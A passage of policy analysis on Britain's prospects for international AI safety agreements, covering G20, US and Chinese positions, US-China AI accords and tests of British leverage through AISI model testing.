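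The most recent agreed language is not what Burnham would want. Before G20 ministers met in North Carolina in September 2026, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to create new bodies to govern AI. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and safety. The meeting ended with a consensus statement, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The American lobby group C4IP (2026) congratulated the hosts on the accompanying "Carolina Principles" and welcomed their recognition that delaying innovation has drawbacks as well as benefits. Britain is a member of the G20, so it presumably agreed to this language less than three months before Burnham announced his own principles.

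Trump has not softened much since. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled its development (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)). Burnham might get him to agree that the risks need careful management, but is much less likely to get him to accept a requirement for independent checks on American companies.

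China sounds more cooperative. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping, speaking in Shenzhen, called for AI to remain under human control, which is close to Burnham's main principle. But China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for setting standards, and it promotes open-source AI, as its vice-minister of commerce told the September meeting (Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026)). A rule that stopped companies from publishing dangerous open-weight models would therefore restrict something China considers a strength.

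Wilkinson and colleagues think these obstacles are built into the industry. They argue that the United States has no reason to restrict its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to secret model files. Their paper came out in March 2026, and the American interventions three months later fit their point about the United States well. They expect rapid progress only after an AI crisis, just as governments agreed international nuclear safety rules after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

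The US and China have nonetheless reached two small agreements without a disaster to prompt them. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said after the Shenzhen meeting (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Both agreements are useful, but neither limits what a company may build, and Britain was not a party to either.

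Turobov (2025) examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that the passages on AI governance never used the language of competition, race or rivalry. This supports a more hopeful reading of the G20's record, but diplomats are skilled at avoiding such words, and the race continued throughout those years. Members can also refuse to take part. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in South Africa, and the other leaders issued a declaration without it. An AI agreement reached without the United States would leave out most of the companies it was meant to cover.

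At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final statement. Burnham's government was not in office then, but other countries may ask how long the new policy will last.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China to take part. On the evidence so far, the two countries might accept a short text on human control and voluntary incident reporting, but they are unlikely to accept compulsory outside checks by November 2027 unless something alarms them first.

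Britain could use the same year to build a stronger arrangement with fewer countries. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to promote cooperation among middle powers. With the group of countries in the earlier calculation, a local delay would cost a company £50 million a month instead of £6 million, which is enough for it to notice. The writer Sebastian Mallaby, interviewed in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), is more doubtful and expects Europe to have to follow America's lead.

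The middle powers could also prepare for the crisis that Wilkinson and colleagues expect. Their paper recommends drafting treaty texts in advance, agreeing which risks are unacceptable, and giving bodies like AISI a formal role in an emergency. Britain could do most of this without American permission, at the risk of wasting some officials' time if the crisis never comes.

### Events that would test British leverage

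The first test is the Miami summit later in December. If the leaders' statement mentions AISI's proposed standards or independent checks, Burnham will have moved the G20 beyond its September position. If it repeats the Carolina Principles, he will start his presidency with an agreed text that his opponents can quote against him.

Other tests will take longer, and they depend more on what companies do than on what governments sign:

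- AISI gets the next leading American models before release, including from a company that expects bad results.
- A developer delays or changes a launch worldwide because of something AISI found. A delay in Britain alone would show only that the company could do without British customers for a while.
- Ministers use their planned powers under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to demand a test that an American developer doesn't want, and the developer complies. Washington's reaction would be as informative as the company's.
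- A Chinese developer lets AISI test an open-weight model before publishing it, and holds it back if the results are bad.

British leverage would look weaker if laboratories moved their most sensitive research out of London after a bill passed, or if the share of models that reach Britain late rose well above the present 7%. It would also look weaker if ministers withdrew a demand after an American threat, as they did with Apple, because developers would then have good reason to expect them to withdraw the next one too.
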